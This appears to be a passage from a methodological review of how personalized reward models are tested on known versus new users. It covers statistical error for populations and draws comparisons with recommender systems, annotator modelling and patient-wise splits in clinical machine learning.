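Chen and colleagues' experiment also used a variant of Reddit TLDR in which summary length, rather than the labelers' own tastes, determines the label. The majority always prefers the longer summary and the minority the shorter one, so a single comparison is enough, in principle, to tell which group a new user belongs to. A gain of 36 points is possible because the two groups give opposite answers and a pooled model can follow only one of them. The gains computed above from the labelers' real choices are all at most 6.2 points.

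(The percentage sign can mislead across papers too. Cai and colleagues report a 1.1% improvement for known PRISM users, but this is relative. The accuracy rises from 64.6% to 65.3%, or 0.7 points. By the same measure, PAL's 36 points over P-DPO would be an improvement of 66%.)

### Why known users may benefit more

**Longer histories.** Known users often supply more labels than new users, 45 against 9 in the VRF experiments on PersonalLLM. The gains there are:

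| | Very diverse | Moderately diverse | Near uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPL | −3.9 / −3.6 | −3.8 / −3.6 | −3.1 / −3.1 |
| PAL | −1.5 / −1.2 | −1.8 / −1.8 | −1.8 / −1.8 |
| LoRe | −0.9 / −1.9 | −1.5 / −2.3 | −2.1 / −2.1 |
| PReF | +4.1 / −9.4 | +2.9 / −8.6 | −0.5 / −4.2 |
| VRF | +5.3 / +4.6 | +4.4 / +3.7 | +2.0 / +1.8 |

In the most diverse population, PReF's gain drops by 13.5 points from known to new users, while VRF's drops by only 0.7 with the same numbers of labels. The effect of a shorter history therefore depends on the method. PReF may do worse on new users because it fits its weights too closely to their nine choices, which would make a pooled model safer. In the near-uniform population, where most people's tastes are closer to the average, PReF loses less on new users and has nothing to gain on known ones.

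Label counts can't explain the results for PAL on PRISM in the first paper, where known and new users supply almost equally many.

Training adjusts the shared part of the model to the tastes and topics of the people in the training data. A large network may pick up patterns that hold for the 643 people in the PRISM training block and the subjects they like to discuss, but not for anyone else. In the experiments of Bose and colleagues, PAL's network has about 2.4 million trainable parameters, while the PRISM training block has about 2,500 comparisons. LoRe with ten base rewards would have about 47,000 trainable parameters.

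The pooled baseline trains on the same people, so it can also do better on known users. This could explain part of its 3.0-point difference between known and new PRISM users in the first paper. The gain excludes any advantage the two models share, so a drop in the gain reflects only the personalized model's additional dependence on known users.

**Easier people or comparisons.** One group may contain people with more common tastes or test comparisons with a clearer winner. The experiments of Choi and colleagues with simulated users make it possible to see this effect, because they include an "oracle" that knows which attribute each user judges by. It has a separate reward model for each type of user, trained on all the comparisons in the pool, so it doesn't have to learn anything from a new user's labels. With the smaller of their two language models and the same number of labels from every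 known user, the results are:

| | Accuracy of pooled baseline, % | Gain of CoPL | Gain of oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2 | 61.8 / 62.8 | +2.0 / +1.1 | +2.7 / +1.8 |
| UF-P-4 | 56.2 / 55.7 | +6.4 / +6.0 | +5.4 / +5.7 |

On UF-P-2, CoPL's gain is 0.9 points smaller for new users, and the oracle's gain shrinks by the same amount. Personalization had less to improve in the new users' test comparisons, so the smaller gain doesn't show that CoPL adapts poorly to them. CoPL's accuracy is slightly higher for new users, at 63.9% compared with 63.8%, even though its gain is smaller.

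A small difference in the mix of comparisons would be enough to make the pooled baseline score higher for new users than for known users. Unlike Poddar and colleagues, Choi and colleagues kept the pairs on which both types of user agree. For known users, the baseline gets 74.5% of those pairs right and 49.9% of the pairs on which the types disagree. Its overall accuracy of 61.8% implies that the types agree on about 48.5% of the test pairs. If they agreed on about 52.5% of the pairs for the 100 new users, the same accuracies would give the observed 62.8%, and a personalized model would have fewer pairs to improve on.

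### Separating the causes

Refitting the known users' parts separates the effect of a longer history from the other causes. After training the model once, a researcher measures its accuracy in three ways:

1. on known users, with the user parts stored from training (a_stored)
2. on the same known users, after deleting the stored parts and fitting new ones from k comparisons each (a_refit)
3. on new users, with user parts fitted from k comparisons each (a_new)

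Let p_known and p_new be the pooled baseline's accuracies on the two groups. The difference between the two gains is then

(a_stored − p_known) − (a_new − p_new) = (a_stored − a_refit) + [(a_refit − p_known) − (a_new − p_new)]

The first term on the right shows how much known users benefit from their longer histories and from any difference between the way the model computes stored and fitted parts. The term in square brackets compares known and new users with equally many labels. Here is an invented example with k = 9:

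| | Known, stored | Known, refitted | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized model | 72% | 67% | 64% |
| Pooled baseline | 62% | 62% | 61% |
| Gain | +10 | +5 | +3 |

The gain is 7 points larger for known users than for new ones. Five of those points disappear when the model has only nine comparisons from each known user, so more labels from new users might close much of the gap. The other two points come either from the shared part of the model fitting known users better or from a difference between the two groups.

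The researcher can tell these apart by training a second model from scratch with the known and new users swapped, then averaging each score over the two models. Each person then counts once as a known user and once as a new one, with the same test comparisons, so differences between the groups cancel out. If two points still remain, they come from the shared part, and training on more people might help more than asking each new user for additional labels.

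The comparisons used for refitting must be separate from both the training and the test comparisons. Training has already adjusted the shared part to the known users' training choices, so refitting on those choices would give known users an advantage that new users can't have. Reddit TLDR has enough data for this: when 100 or 150 labels per known worker are used for training, each worker has on average more than 1,800 unused labels in the training half, and the researcher can draw 50 of them to match the new users. Separating the comparisons is much harder with the first paper's version of PRISM, where setting aside four per person would use up the whole training block.

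None of the results tables above includes a refitted score for known users. This score would be especially informative for PAL on PRISM. PAL's representations of new users hardly changed with more comparisons, so the fitting step may be failing. If so, refitting known users' weights would also lower their score from 70.8% to near the pooled baseline. If their score stayed near 70%, the fitting step would be working, and the problem would be that the shared part of the model suits only the users whose data trained it.

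## What the scores estimate about people who were not tested

A model's accuracy on 20 Reddit TLDR workers can be measured precisely and still be only a rough estimate of its accuracy for everyone else. Testing the model on thousands more choices from the same workers makes the measurement more precise but hardly improves the estimate for other people.

### Two quantities behind one score

Let a_u be the share of person u's choices that the model would get right if u could go on judging new comparisons forever. A test has only n comparisons from each of m people, so it can only estimate a_u. The average score over those m people can serve as an estimate of two quantities:

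- the average of a_u over a fixed list, the m people in the test
- the average of a_u over the population from which the researcher drew them

A company that tests a model on all 20 members of the team that will use it needs the average for those 20 people, while a company that plans to release the model to the public needs the average for the population.

This choice is separate from the choice between known and new users. Adding more known users makes a known-user test more precise, but the test still doesn't measure performance for people outside the training data. The errors calculated below reflect only chance variation in who took part and which comparisons they judged.

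### The error with m users and n comparisons each

Give each test comparison a score of 1 if the model predicts it correctly and 0 if not. For person u, these scores have variance a_u(1 − a_u). Let W be the average of this variance over people, and let B be the variance of a_u between people. (This B has nothing to do with the number of base rewards.) The error of the average score then follows in three steps:

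1. A person's measured accuracy is an average of n scores, so it varies around a_u with a variance of W/n on average.
2. For a fixed list, this is the only source of error. Averaging over m people divides it by m, which gives W/(mn).
3. For a population, a different draw of people would also have different values of a_u. This adds B to each person's variance, so the average over m people has variance (W/n + B)/m.

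*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance in the same way for ordinary language model tests, but treats questions, rather than people, as the sample from a larger pool.

Suppose W = 0.20 and B = 0.01. The accuracy a_u then has a standard deviation of 10 points between people. W + B always equals the average accuracy times one minus the average accuracy, so these values fit a model that is right 70% of the time. The standard errors, which are the square roots of the variances, are in percentage points:

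| Users | Test comparisons each | Standard error for these users | Standard error for the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 20 | unlimited | 0 | 2.2 |
| 643 | 4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The top and bottom rows both use 2,000 comparisons. The error for the people tested is the same however the researcher distributes the comparisons, but the error for the population is more than twice as large with 20 people as with 2,000.

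Reddit TLDR has about 2,000 test comparisons for each of 20 new workers. With the same W and B, the standard error is 0.2 points for those workers and 2.2 for the population. Treating all 40,000 comparisons as independent also gives 0.2 points, about a tenth of the correct standard error for a claim about people in general. The same mistake occurs in other language model tests. In a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

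Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the need for this kind of correction depends on how the researcher obtained the sample and what the result should describe. One reason to correct is that the population contains groups that are missing from the sample. Here each person is a group of comparisons, so a claim about the public needs the B/m term, but a claim about only the 20 people tested doesn't. If a company tests 20 of its 40 employees and makes a claim about all 40, half of the B/m term remains, and the standard error is 1.9 points.

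### Estimating the error from results

A researcher can calculate the standard error for a population by dividing the standard deviation of the m people's measured accuracies by √m. This doesn't require knowing W and B, because the measured accuracies already vary for both reasons.

Papers rarely report the standard deviation of accuracy across users, but Cai and colleagues give enough information for a rough estimate. Their model, MRM, averages 64.9% accuracy on new PRISM users and 53.2% on the lower-scoring half of them. If the users' accuracies roughly follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 15 points. With 643 users, the standard error of the overall average, as an estimate for the population, is then about 0.6 points.

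With ten test comparisons per person, chance alone would produce a 15-point spread in scores if the model were 65% accurate for everyone, so the spread doesn't show that some people are harder to predict than others. Cai and colleagues note that methods do worse than random guessing on the lowest-scoring PRISM users, and they attribute this to preferences that are hard to learn. But selecting the lowest scorers after the test also selects people who scored low by chance. A fairer check would use half of each person's test comparisons to identify the hard users and the other half to score them.

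The uncertainty in a gain depends on how much the difference in accuracy between the two models varies across people. Some people are easy to predict for both the personalized model and the pooled baseline, so subtracting each person's two accuracies removes much of this shared variation. Suppose each model's accuracy has a standard error of 2.4 points with 20 users, and the two accuracies have a correlation of 0.8 across people. The gain then has a standard error of 1.5 points, compared with 3.5 if the researcher ignores the pairing. Even with pairing, a gain measured on 20 people has to exceed about 3 points before its 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

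Miller recommends this paired calculation and gives a version for grouped data. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library for such calculations. In their results tables, Bose et al. and Cai et al. give a standard deviation for each model's accuracy but not for the gain, so readers can't do the calculation themselves.

### Why more splits don't supply more people

Both teams average their results over 20 random splits, and on Reddit TLDR every split divides the same 40 workers. Running all of the roughly 138 billion ways to choose 20 workers from 40 would give the average accuracy on these 40 people almost exactly. But with B = 0.01, the standard error for the population would still be √(0.01/40), or 1.6 points.

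The standard deviation across splits can therefore mislead. In the example, it would also be about 1.6 points for a model whose accuracy on each worker doesn't depend on the split. Dividing it by √20, as one would for 20 independent experiments, gives 0.35 points. This measures how closely 20 splits approximate the result of running every possible split, and it would keep shrinking with more splits even if no new workers took part.

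The spread between splits does help to estimate how much the workers differ. Both papers use Skywork-Reward off the shelf, without further training, so its scores change between splits mainly because each split tests a different group of workers. If accuracy has a standard deviation of S between workers, the average over a random 20 of the 40 has a standard deviation of S/√40. Cai and colleagues report 0.8 points across splits for one version of Skywork-Reward, which implies that S is about 5. Bose and colleagues report 1.2 to 1.5 points, which implies 8 to 9. The 10 points in the example are therefore somewhat high for Reddit TLDR. If S is 5, testing 20 workers would give a standard error of 1.1 points for the population.

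Repeating the split changes which workers train the shared part, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky training group, but it can't replace recruiting more people. Cai and colleagues mark some of MRM's improvements as statistically significant. If their test treats the 20 splits as independent experiments, the significance applies to these 40 workers, not to labelers in general.

### A bound with separate terms for people and comparisons

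Barreto and colleagues prove a guarantee, their Proposition 1, that contains the same two variances. Suppose a researcher fixes a model, draws m people at random from a population and collects n comparisons from each. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference between the model's average loss on these data and its average loss over the whole population is at most

(1/3m) · [g + √(g² + 18 · g · m · (W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ)

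The paper uses a version of the usual log loss, but the proof works for any loss between 0 and 1. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, W and B are the same as above and the bound applies to accuracy.

- **g** is the price of confidence. It is 3.7 for 95% confidence and 5.3 for 99%.
- **W/n** comes from the limited number of comparisons per person and disappears as n grows.
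- **B** comes from differences between people. It is not divided by n, so more comparisons from the same people can't reduce it.
- **m** reduces everything. Once m is large, four times as many people halve the bound.

With W = 0.20, B = 0.01 and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.152 (15.2 percentage points) for 20 people with 100 comparisons each. It is still 0.148 with unlimited comparisons from the same 20 people. It is 0.028 for 643 people with four comparisons each.

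The standard errors give much smaller margins of error, 4.8 points for 20 people with 100 comparisons each and 1.9 points for 643 people with four each. The bound is larger because it has to hold for every population with the given variances, including one where the model fails badly for a few people whom a small sample would probably miss. With m = 20, it would be 12.3 points even if W and B were both zero. The standard error is therefore a better guide to the likely size of the error, and the bound is more useful for showing which kind of data reduces that error.

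Proposition 1 applies to a test because the researcher fixes the model before seeing the test data. Training selects a model that does well on the training data, so Barreto and colleagues need a second result. It doubles the bound and replaces g with ln(2N/δ), where N is roughly the number of meaningfully different models that training could choose from. It also adds a small term for treating similar models as one, and uses the variances of the worst model. If N were a million and the variances stayed the same, the result would guarantee nothing for 20 raters with 100 comparisons each, and would allow an error of about 13 points for 643 raters with four each. N is vastly larger than a million for a language model, so the result gives no usable number, but it supports the general prediction that training on more raters helps with new users.

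### One comparison per person?

For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when every comparison comes from a different person. Barreto and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be feasible. It also conflicts with how their model learns, because one comparison provides very little information about a rater's personal weights.

In a new-user test, each person must also supply an adaptation set of k comparisons before the first test comparison, so a person with one test comparison provides k + 1 labels. For a fixed total number of labels, the standard error for the population is smallest when n, the number of test comparisons per person, is about √(kW/B). With k = 9 and the same W and B as before, n is about 13. At 13 test comparisons per person, 2,200 labels cover 100 people and give a standard error of 1.6 points. With one test comparison per person, 2,200 labels cover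 220 people, but the standard error is 3.1 points because nine tenths of the labels are used for adaptation.

### What the bound assumes

The scores can be generalized to people who were not tested only if the tested people are independent draws from the population that the claim is about. PRISM participants and Reddit TLDR labelers are not a random sample of the people who use AI assistants, and the activity filters remove the least active participants and labelers. If the people in a test differ from a product's users, testing more of them gives a more precise estimate for a population other than the product's users.

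The loss must have an upper limit. Accuracy has one, but the log loss doesn't, because a model can be wrong with any degree of confidence. Barreto and colleagues cap the log loss at a large value and divide by the cap, so the result lies between 0 and 1.

The model must also be a fixed rule, but a new user's weights don't exist until that person has supplied an adaptation set. The paper therefore treats adaptation as part of the rule. For every prediction, the rule draws some of the person's comparisons, fits the weights and predicts the choice.

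Most tests instead fit the weights once and use them for all of a person's test comparisons. An unlucky adaptation set then lowers all n scores together, which increases B. In the invented population with two opposite tastes, everyone is equally consistent, but the model that uses only a person's labels gets some people's tastes wrong. With five labels each, B is therefore about 0.02, twice the 0.01 assumed above. Repeating the test with different adaptation sets from the same people would reduce this part of the error, but adding more test comparisons wouldn't.

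The formulas also assume that different people's test comparisons are unrelated. In PersonalLLM, all the simulated users judge the same 1,000 test prompts, so an unusually hard set of prompts lowers everyone's score. A million scores from 1,000 users on 1,000 prompts are far less informative than a million scores on separate prompts. To support claims about new prompts, the formulas would need a third variance term, which shrinks only as the number of prompts grows.

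### Experiments with 500 new simulated users

Barreto and colleagues tested their predictions on simulated people who each like or dislike 13 features of a response. They trained models on 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 raters and tested each model on 500 held-out users, with about 100 test comparisons per user. As the number of raters grew, accuracy rose for the held-out users but tended to fall for the raters themselves. The researchers attribute the fall to the model having to learn more people's preferences at once.

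The researchers trained for longer when there were more raters, so that each rater contributed roughly the same number of examples. This matches the theory, which covers the case where the number of raters (m) grows and the number of examples per rater (n) stays the same. But the models with more raters also saw more labels in total, so the experiment can't show whether 100 raters would still beat 20 with the same total number of labels.

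With 60 raters and 32 learned features, accuracy for the held-out users depended on the size of the adaptation set as follows:

| Adaptation comparisons | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, % | 54.8 | 57.5 | 58.9 | 70.5 | 76.6 | 77.7 | 78.4 | 79.0 |

Personalization scored below the pooled baseline of 62.6% with five comparisons and about 8 points above it with ten. That jump of nearly 12 points is surprisingly large. The results for one, three and five comparisons come from an extension of the main experiment, so a difference in setup might explain part of the jump, although the paper doesn't mention one.

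When the researchers kept the pooled baseline's features and used ten comparisons to fit a separate last layer of weights for each new user, accuracy was 62.9%, practically the same as without personalization. The features became useful for new users only when the model was trained with the identity of the rater who made each choice.

With 500 users and the same W and B as before, the standard error for the simulated population is about 0.5 points in a single run. Averaging five runs reduces it further, yet the 99% confidence interval for the result with ten comparisons is ±1.8 points. Much of the remaining uncertainty probably comes from training, since every run uses a new group of raters. The experiment therefore has enough test users for a precise estimate, but only for a population that the researchers defined.

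### Whole reward models as new users

The advantage of the personalized model was less consistent when Barreto and colleagues left out whole reward models. The confidence intervals cover repeated runs with the same left-out model, ten on UltraFeedback and five on PersonalLLM, so they describe how precisely the researchers measured accuracy for that one model. For a claim about unfamiliar users in general, m is the number of left-out models. With B = 0.01, the standard error would be at least 3.5 points for 8 models or 3.2 points for 10, however many runs the researchers added. Even that is optimistic, because the reward models were selected from publicly available ones and are not a random sample.

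Barreto and colleagues suspect that their model's advantage would be larger with the real people behind these reward models, whose tastes probably differ more than the models' do. That is plausible, but people also contradict themselves, so their adaptation sets would be noisier than those of a reward model that always gives the same answer. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

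## What other fields found when they compared the two splits

Researchers who build models to recommend films, predict how people judge texts or diagnose illness from sensor data also train on some people's data and often apply the models to others. Those who tested their models on both known and new people found very different gaps between the two. Film recommenders did almost as well on new users as on known ones, while models that predict text ratings lost nearly all the benefit of knowing who was rating when the annotators were new.

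### Weak and strong generalization

The new-user test with an adaptation set goes back at least to a master's thesis on film ratings, Marlin's *Collaborative Filtering* (2004). Collaborative filtering means predicting what a person will like from many people's ratings. At the time, researchers usually ran only known-user tests. Marlin said these tests measured "weak generalization" and introduced the new-user test to measure "strong generalization."

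He used two public collections of film ratings, EachMovie and MovieLens, and kept only users with at least 20 ratings. The known-user test covered 30,000 people on EachMovie and 5,000 on MovieLens, and the new-user test covered another 5,000 and 1,000. In both tests, the model saw all of a person's ratings except one and predicted the missing one. The table gives the average error as a fraction of the error from random guessing, so lower is better, with known users before the slash and new users after it:

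| | EachMovie | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for everyone (multinomial model) | 0.538 / 0.545 | 0.469 / 0.475 |
| K-medians clustering | 0.463 / 0.469 | 0.450 / 0.456 |
| Vector aspect model | 0.457 / none | 0.434 / none |
| User rating profile model | 0.442 / 0.456 | 0.434 / 0.444 |
| Attitude model | 0.452 / 0.455 | 0.432 / 0.438 |

The vector aspect model has no score for new users because it stores parameters only for the people in its training data. Marlin considered the new-user test more relevant to online services, which can't retrain a model every time someone signs up.

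Personalization helped new users about as much as known ones. On EachMovie, compared with giving everyone the same prediction, the user rating profile model reduced the error by 0.096 for known users and 0.089 for new ones. The attitude model reduced it by 0.086 and 0.090. All seven personalized methods that Marlin tested on both groups kept their advantage with new users, whereas some personalized reward models lose theirs.

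The choice of test still affected the ranking. The user rating profile model was clearly best for known EachMovie users, but practically tied with the attitude model for new ones. Marlin reports each method's lowest error among the model sizes he tried, which probably makes all the reported errors slightly too low.

The two tests gave similar results partly because Marlin's new users had plenty of data. They had rated about 70 films each on EachMovie and 168 on MovieLens, almost the same as the known users, and the model was given all but one of each user's ratings. The test therefore measures how well a model handles new users with long histories, and can't show how it would do with only four ratings per user.

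### Giving the model part of a new user's history

*Variational Autoencoders for Collaborative Filtering* (Liang, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) uses the same design with clicks instead of ratings. The model gets a random 80% of each held-out user's clicks, which the paper calls the fold-in set, and its recommendations are scored on the other 20%. The model therefore adapts to 8 clicks from a user with 10, and to 400 from a user with 500. The average score mixes these cases, so it can't show how much history the model needs.

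Their model, like the reward model of Poddar and colleagues, uses an encoder to compute a user vector, but from clicks instead of comparisons. A second network turns this vector into a probability for each item, and the probabilities must sum to one.

Training also pulls every user's vector towards a common default. When Liang and colleagues gradually increased this pull, ranking quality on validation data first rose and then fell. They therefore stop at the strength that gives the best rankings instead of using the full strength that the standard theory prescribes.

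*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019) independently reproduced the results on two of three datasets, where the model far outperformed every method based on similar users or items. On one of those datasets, however, a simpler linear method beat the model on one measure.

New users are easier for film recommenders to handle than for reward models because other users have already rated the same films. The average film has about 1,300 ratings in Marlin's EachMovie training data, which gives the model plenty of evidence about who likes it. A new PRISM participant, by contrast, rates responses that no one in training has rated.

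Viewers also choose which films to rate. Marlin points out that people probably watch films they expect to like, so the ratings they supply, including the hidden ones, aren't a random sample of their opinions. A reward model, however, has to compare whatever responses a language model writes, including ones the user would never have chosen.

### Predicting how annotators judge texts

Annotators are people who label data, for instance by rating how offensive a comment is. Many researchers now keep annotators' disagreements in their datasets instead of removing them. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes the third in a series of competitions for models that learn from such disagreement.

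Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested whether a language model can predict one annotator's ratings from that person's age, gender, race and education. They combined five datasets on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment, with 147,297 ratings in total. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, with the kind of output layer that reward models use, on four versions of the input:

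- the text alone
- the text and the annotator's four attributes
- the text and an ID number for the annotator
- the text, the attributes and the ID

The text-only version corresponds to a pooled baseline. The researchers trained each version 30 times with different random seeds and tested it on two splits. The instance split pairs known annotators with new texts. The annotator split uses new annotators, who supply no ratings before the test.

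On the instance split, attributes improved the predictions in all five datasets. Annotator IDs improved them much more, and adding attributes to the IDs made no substantial difference. On the annotator split, all these gains practically disappeared. This was inevitable for IDs, because an ID the model has never seen carries no information. The result for attributes is more surprising, since a new annotator's age or education could in principle help predict their ratings.

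To find out why, Orlikowski and colleagues went back to the instance split and separated annotators with a unique combination of attributes from those with a common one. Among annotators with a college degree, the offensiveness data include only one Black man in his sixties but 17 white women in their fifties. The man's description identifies him, so a model can use it to learn how he rates texts. The women's description doesn't distinguish them from one another, so it can help only if they have something in common that affects their ratings.

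The gains were largest for annotators with unique profiles and were neither consistent nor substantial for those with common ones. This suggests that the model mainly used attributes to identify individuals. The researchers mention another possible explanation, that people with rare profiles have had personal experiences that affect their ratings more strongly. Either way, testing only on known users would have made the attributes look useful for predicting strangers' ratings.

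The two splits also differ in whether the texts are new. In the annotator split, at least 99% of the texts in each dataset appear in the training data with other people's ratings. This makes the text-only model a stronger baseline than it is on the instance split. A test with new annotators and new texts would show whether attributes help when the model hasn't seen other people's ratings of the same texts.

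Other evidence on annotators is mixed. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Deng and colleagues in which models with learned annotator vectors didn't beat a text-only baseline on unseen annotators. They also cite 2023 work by Fleisig and colleagues in which adding annotator attributes to the text improved predictions of individual ratings, while adding annotator IDs made them worse.

These results are for strict cold start, with k = 0. The data would have allowed an adaptation set, because annotators in four of the five datasets rated 40 to 50 texts each on average. *More Similar than Dissimilar* (2025), a paper on recognizing emotion in speech, describes earlier work that did use adaptation data, in one version to tune only the annotator's vector. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) trains its models on hundreds of labels from each of a few recurring annotators, and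 leaves open the cold-start problem of new annotators who have only a few examples.

The main lesson for reward models is that when a method uses a description of the user, a gain on known users may mean only that the description identifies them, as a name would. Methods that learn from a new user's own comparisons use information that the models in *Beyond Demographics* weren't given, so the failure of attributes doesn't imply that those methods will fail too.

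### Dividing medical data by record or by patient

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, studied programs that predict health outcomes from phone and wearable sensor data. Each patient contributes many records, such as short stretches of movement data. A record-wise split assigns records to training and test sets at random, so one patient can have records in both. A subject-wise split keeps all of a patient's records in the same set.

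The paper explains the danger with four imaginary people. Two are healthy and walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second. Two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. With a subject-wise split, a program that uses walking speed misclassifies the slow healthy person and the fast patient, so it is right about half the time. With ten records per person and a record-wise split, it is always right, because it can identify each person by their speed and repeat their diagnosis from the training data.

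They then compared the splits on real recordings of 30 people doing six activities, such as walking and sitting. The program had to name the activity:

| | Error, % |
|---|---|
| Record-wise, for any number of people | about 2 |
| Subject-wise, training on one person and testing on another | 27 |
| Subject-wise, training on 15 people and testing on 15 | 9 |
| Subject-wise, training on 29 people and testing on one | about 7 |

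Everyone in this experiment did all six activities, so, unlike in the Parkinson's example, recognizing the person doesn't reveal the answer. The program may have learned how each person moves, which would be useful in an app that has labelled recordings of its owner. Even for that app, 2% may be optimistic, because the records cover at most about 15 minutes per person and the random split ignores their order in time.

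Saeb and colleagues also simulated healthy and sick people and compared both estimates with the error on ten newly generated people. The subject-wise estimate was close to that error, while the record-wise estimate was far too low. The difference between the two estimates shrank as the number of people in the data grew, because individuals became harder to recognize.

Of the 62 published studies in one review, 28 had used a record-wise split. Among the 47 studies with usable figures, the median error was 5.6% for record-wise splits and 13.0% for subject-wise splits. The studies covered different conditions and used different sensors, so the split may not explain the whole difference in error.

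### The case against always dividing by patient

Max Little, who reviewed the paper before publication, objected to a general rule in favour of subject-wise splits. His argument appears in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al.* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), with a comment by Gaël Varoquaux and a reply from Saeb's team.

Little starts from the standard assumption that training and test records are independent draws from the same distribution. If each record comes from picking a person at random from a group and then taking one measurement of that person, records from the same person resemble each other but are still independent draws. A random split satisfies the assumption because it gives the training and test sets the same mix of people. A subject-wise split violates it because the test set contains people whose measurements follow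 a different distribution from those in training.

He supports this with data from an earlier study of speech in Parkinson's disease. For the feature he examined, every person's values differed significantly from everyone else's, while successive records from the same person were almost uncorrelated. He argues that leaving out a whole person can remove a pattern the model needs, so a subject-wise test may make the method look worse than it is.

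Little also warns that a subject-wise split doesn't remove other misleading patterns. If all the healthy people in a study are younger than the patients, a program could pass the test by detecting age. He suggests running both splits and looking for such a pattern if the results disagree.

Saeb's team replied that a diagnostic program has to work on people who aren't in the data. If the researchers recruited participants at random from the target population, a held-out participant fairly represents the next patient. The program then has to handle the mismatch that troubles Little, since the next patient's measurements will also differ from those in training. The team agreed that subject-wise scores can still be too good if developers keep adjusting a program after seeing its results on the same held-out people.

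The two sides largely describe different uses. Little's model justifies a random split if future records come from the same group of people and don't depend on their order in time. If a program is meant to follow known patients over time, Varoquaux and Saeb's team both want later records held out. If it is meant to diagnose new patients, Varoquaux agrees that all of a person's data should be on one side of the split.

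Little's point about missing patterns matters most when there are few people. In the activity data, training on 29 people instead of 15 reduced the error from 9% to about 7%. A test that holds out half the participants therefore overstates the error of a program trained on nearly all of them. The same could happen with reward models. Bose and colleagues, for example, train on only half of their PRISM users, but a developer could train the final version on all of them.

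*Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation*, a study of 24 minipigs, uses both splits, treating the record-wise score as too high and the subject-wise score as too low. That is reasonable with so few animals, but the subject-wise score may be only slightly too low when the training data contain thousands of individuals.

A patient's diagnosis is often the same in all their records, so a program that recognizes the patient can simply repeat it. A reward model can't do the same, because recognizing a user doesn't reveal which of two new responses they prefer. It still has to learn the user's taste, and if it does, its better accuracy for that user is a real benefit.

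A new user of an assistant can rate a few responses before the reward model is tested on them, but a new patient can't supply a few correct diagnoses of their own condition before a program examines them. The subject-wise tests of diagnosis therefore have no adaptation set, so their results can't show how much a reward model would improve after a new user's first ten comparisons.

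## Which deployment claims each split supports

Little disagreed with Saeb's team largely about which patients a program would serve. The same question applies to personalized reward models. A claim like "our model personalizes well" is testable only if it specifies whose choices the model will predict and what data about those people it will have when it predicts them.

| Claim | Test it needs | What the test leaves unproved |
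|---|---|---|
| "It improves predictions for our existing raters" | Known users, scored on comparisons they made after the training data | Whether it works for people who join later |
| "It works for a new customer after 10 ratings" | New users, k = 10 | Whether it works for customers who rate less, or never |
| "It works at sign-up" | New users, k = 0, with only the information a new account would contain | How fast it improves once ratings arrive |
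| "It works in another country or product" | New users from that country or product, with none of its data in training | Whether it works in a third one |
| "It keeps working as tastes change" | A split by date, with scores for several gaps between training and test | Whether it survives changes after the last test date |
| "People will prefer the responses it leads to" | Blind comparisons of newly written responses | Whether the preference lasts over months of use |

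Many claims combine several rows. For example, "it works for new customers in Brazil after 10 ratings" needs a test on Brazilian users who are absent from training, with k = 10. Each test also needs a pooled baseline.

### Existing raters

The known-user test is the right one for a product whose users rarely change. Suppose a law firm gives its 200 lawyers a drafting assistant and collects hundreds of ratings from each. The firm wants to know how well the model will predict these lawyers' next choices. A new-user test would train the model on ratings from perhaps 150 lawyers, then test it on the other 50 using only ten ratings from each (k = 10). This would probably understate the model's accuracy, because the finished product will learn from all 200 lawyers and have far more than ten ratings from each.

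A developer who retrains the model less often needs a more stable user base for the known-user score to apply. If the firm retrains every month, a lawyer who joins in March is a known user by April. But if an app never retrains its model after launch and 10% of its users are replaced each month, then after six months the known-user score applies only to the 53% of users who were there at launch.

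### New customers who rate, and those who don't

A new-user test with k = 50, like the one on Reddit TLDR, supports a claim about newcomers who will rate 50 pairs, but not about those who rate none.

Suppose 10% of a product's new customers rate ten responses each, the other 90% rate nothing, and all of them use the product equally. A new-user test with k = 10 finds a gain of 5 points. If everyone else gets predictions as good as the pooled baseline's, the average gain over all new customers is only 0.5 points. If the model's default is 2 points worse than the baseline, the average is

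0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.3 points

and the pooled model would serve new customers better overall. The developer could avoid this loss by using the pooled model until a customer has supplied ten ratings, but the average gain would still be only 0.5 points.

Volunteers may also have different tastes from people who never rate, or apply their tastes more consistently. The product's records can't show whether they do, because people who never rate leave no choices to compare with the model's predictions. A researcher could pay a random sample of non-raters to label some test comparisons and withhold all those labels from the model. This would test the model on non-raters at k = 0, although those who accept the offer may still differ from those who decline.

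The evidence for small k, the number of past comparisons available per person, is mixed. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model that uses a few of a person's past comparisons to write a description of their tastes and a list of scoring criteria, and then scores the responses. On Chatbot Arena data, versions trained to use one, two, three and four comparisons per person had accuracies of 59.8%, 64.6%, 72.7% and 72.5%, respectively, while a pooled Bradley–Terry model scored 67.2%. With standard errors of about 2 points, these results give some support to a claim about people with three comparisons, but none to a claim about people with only one.

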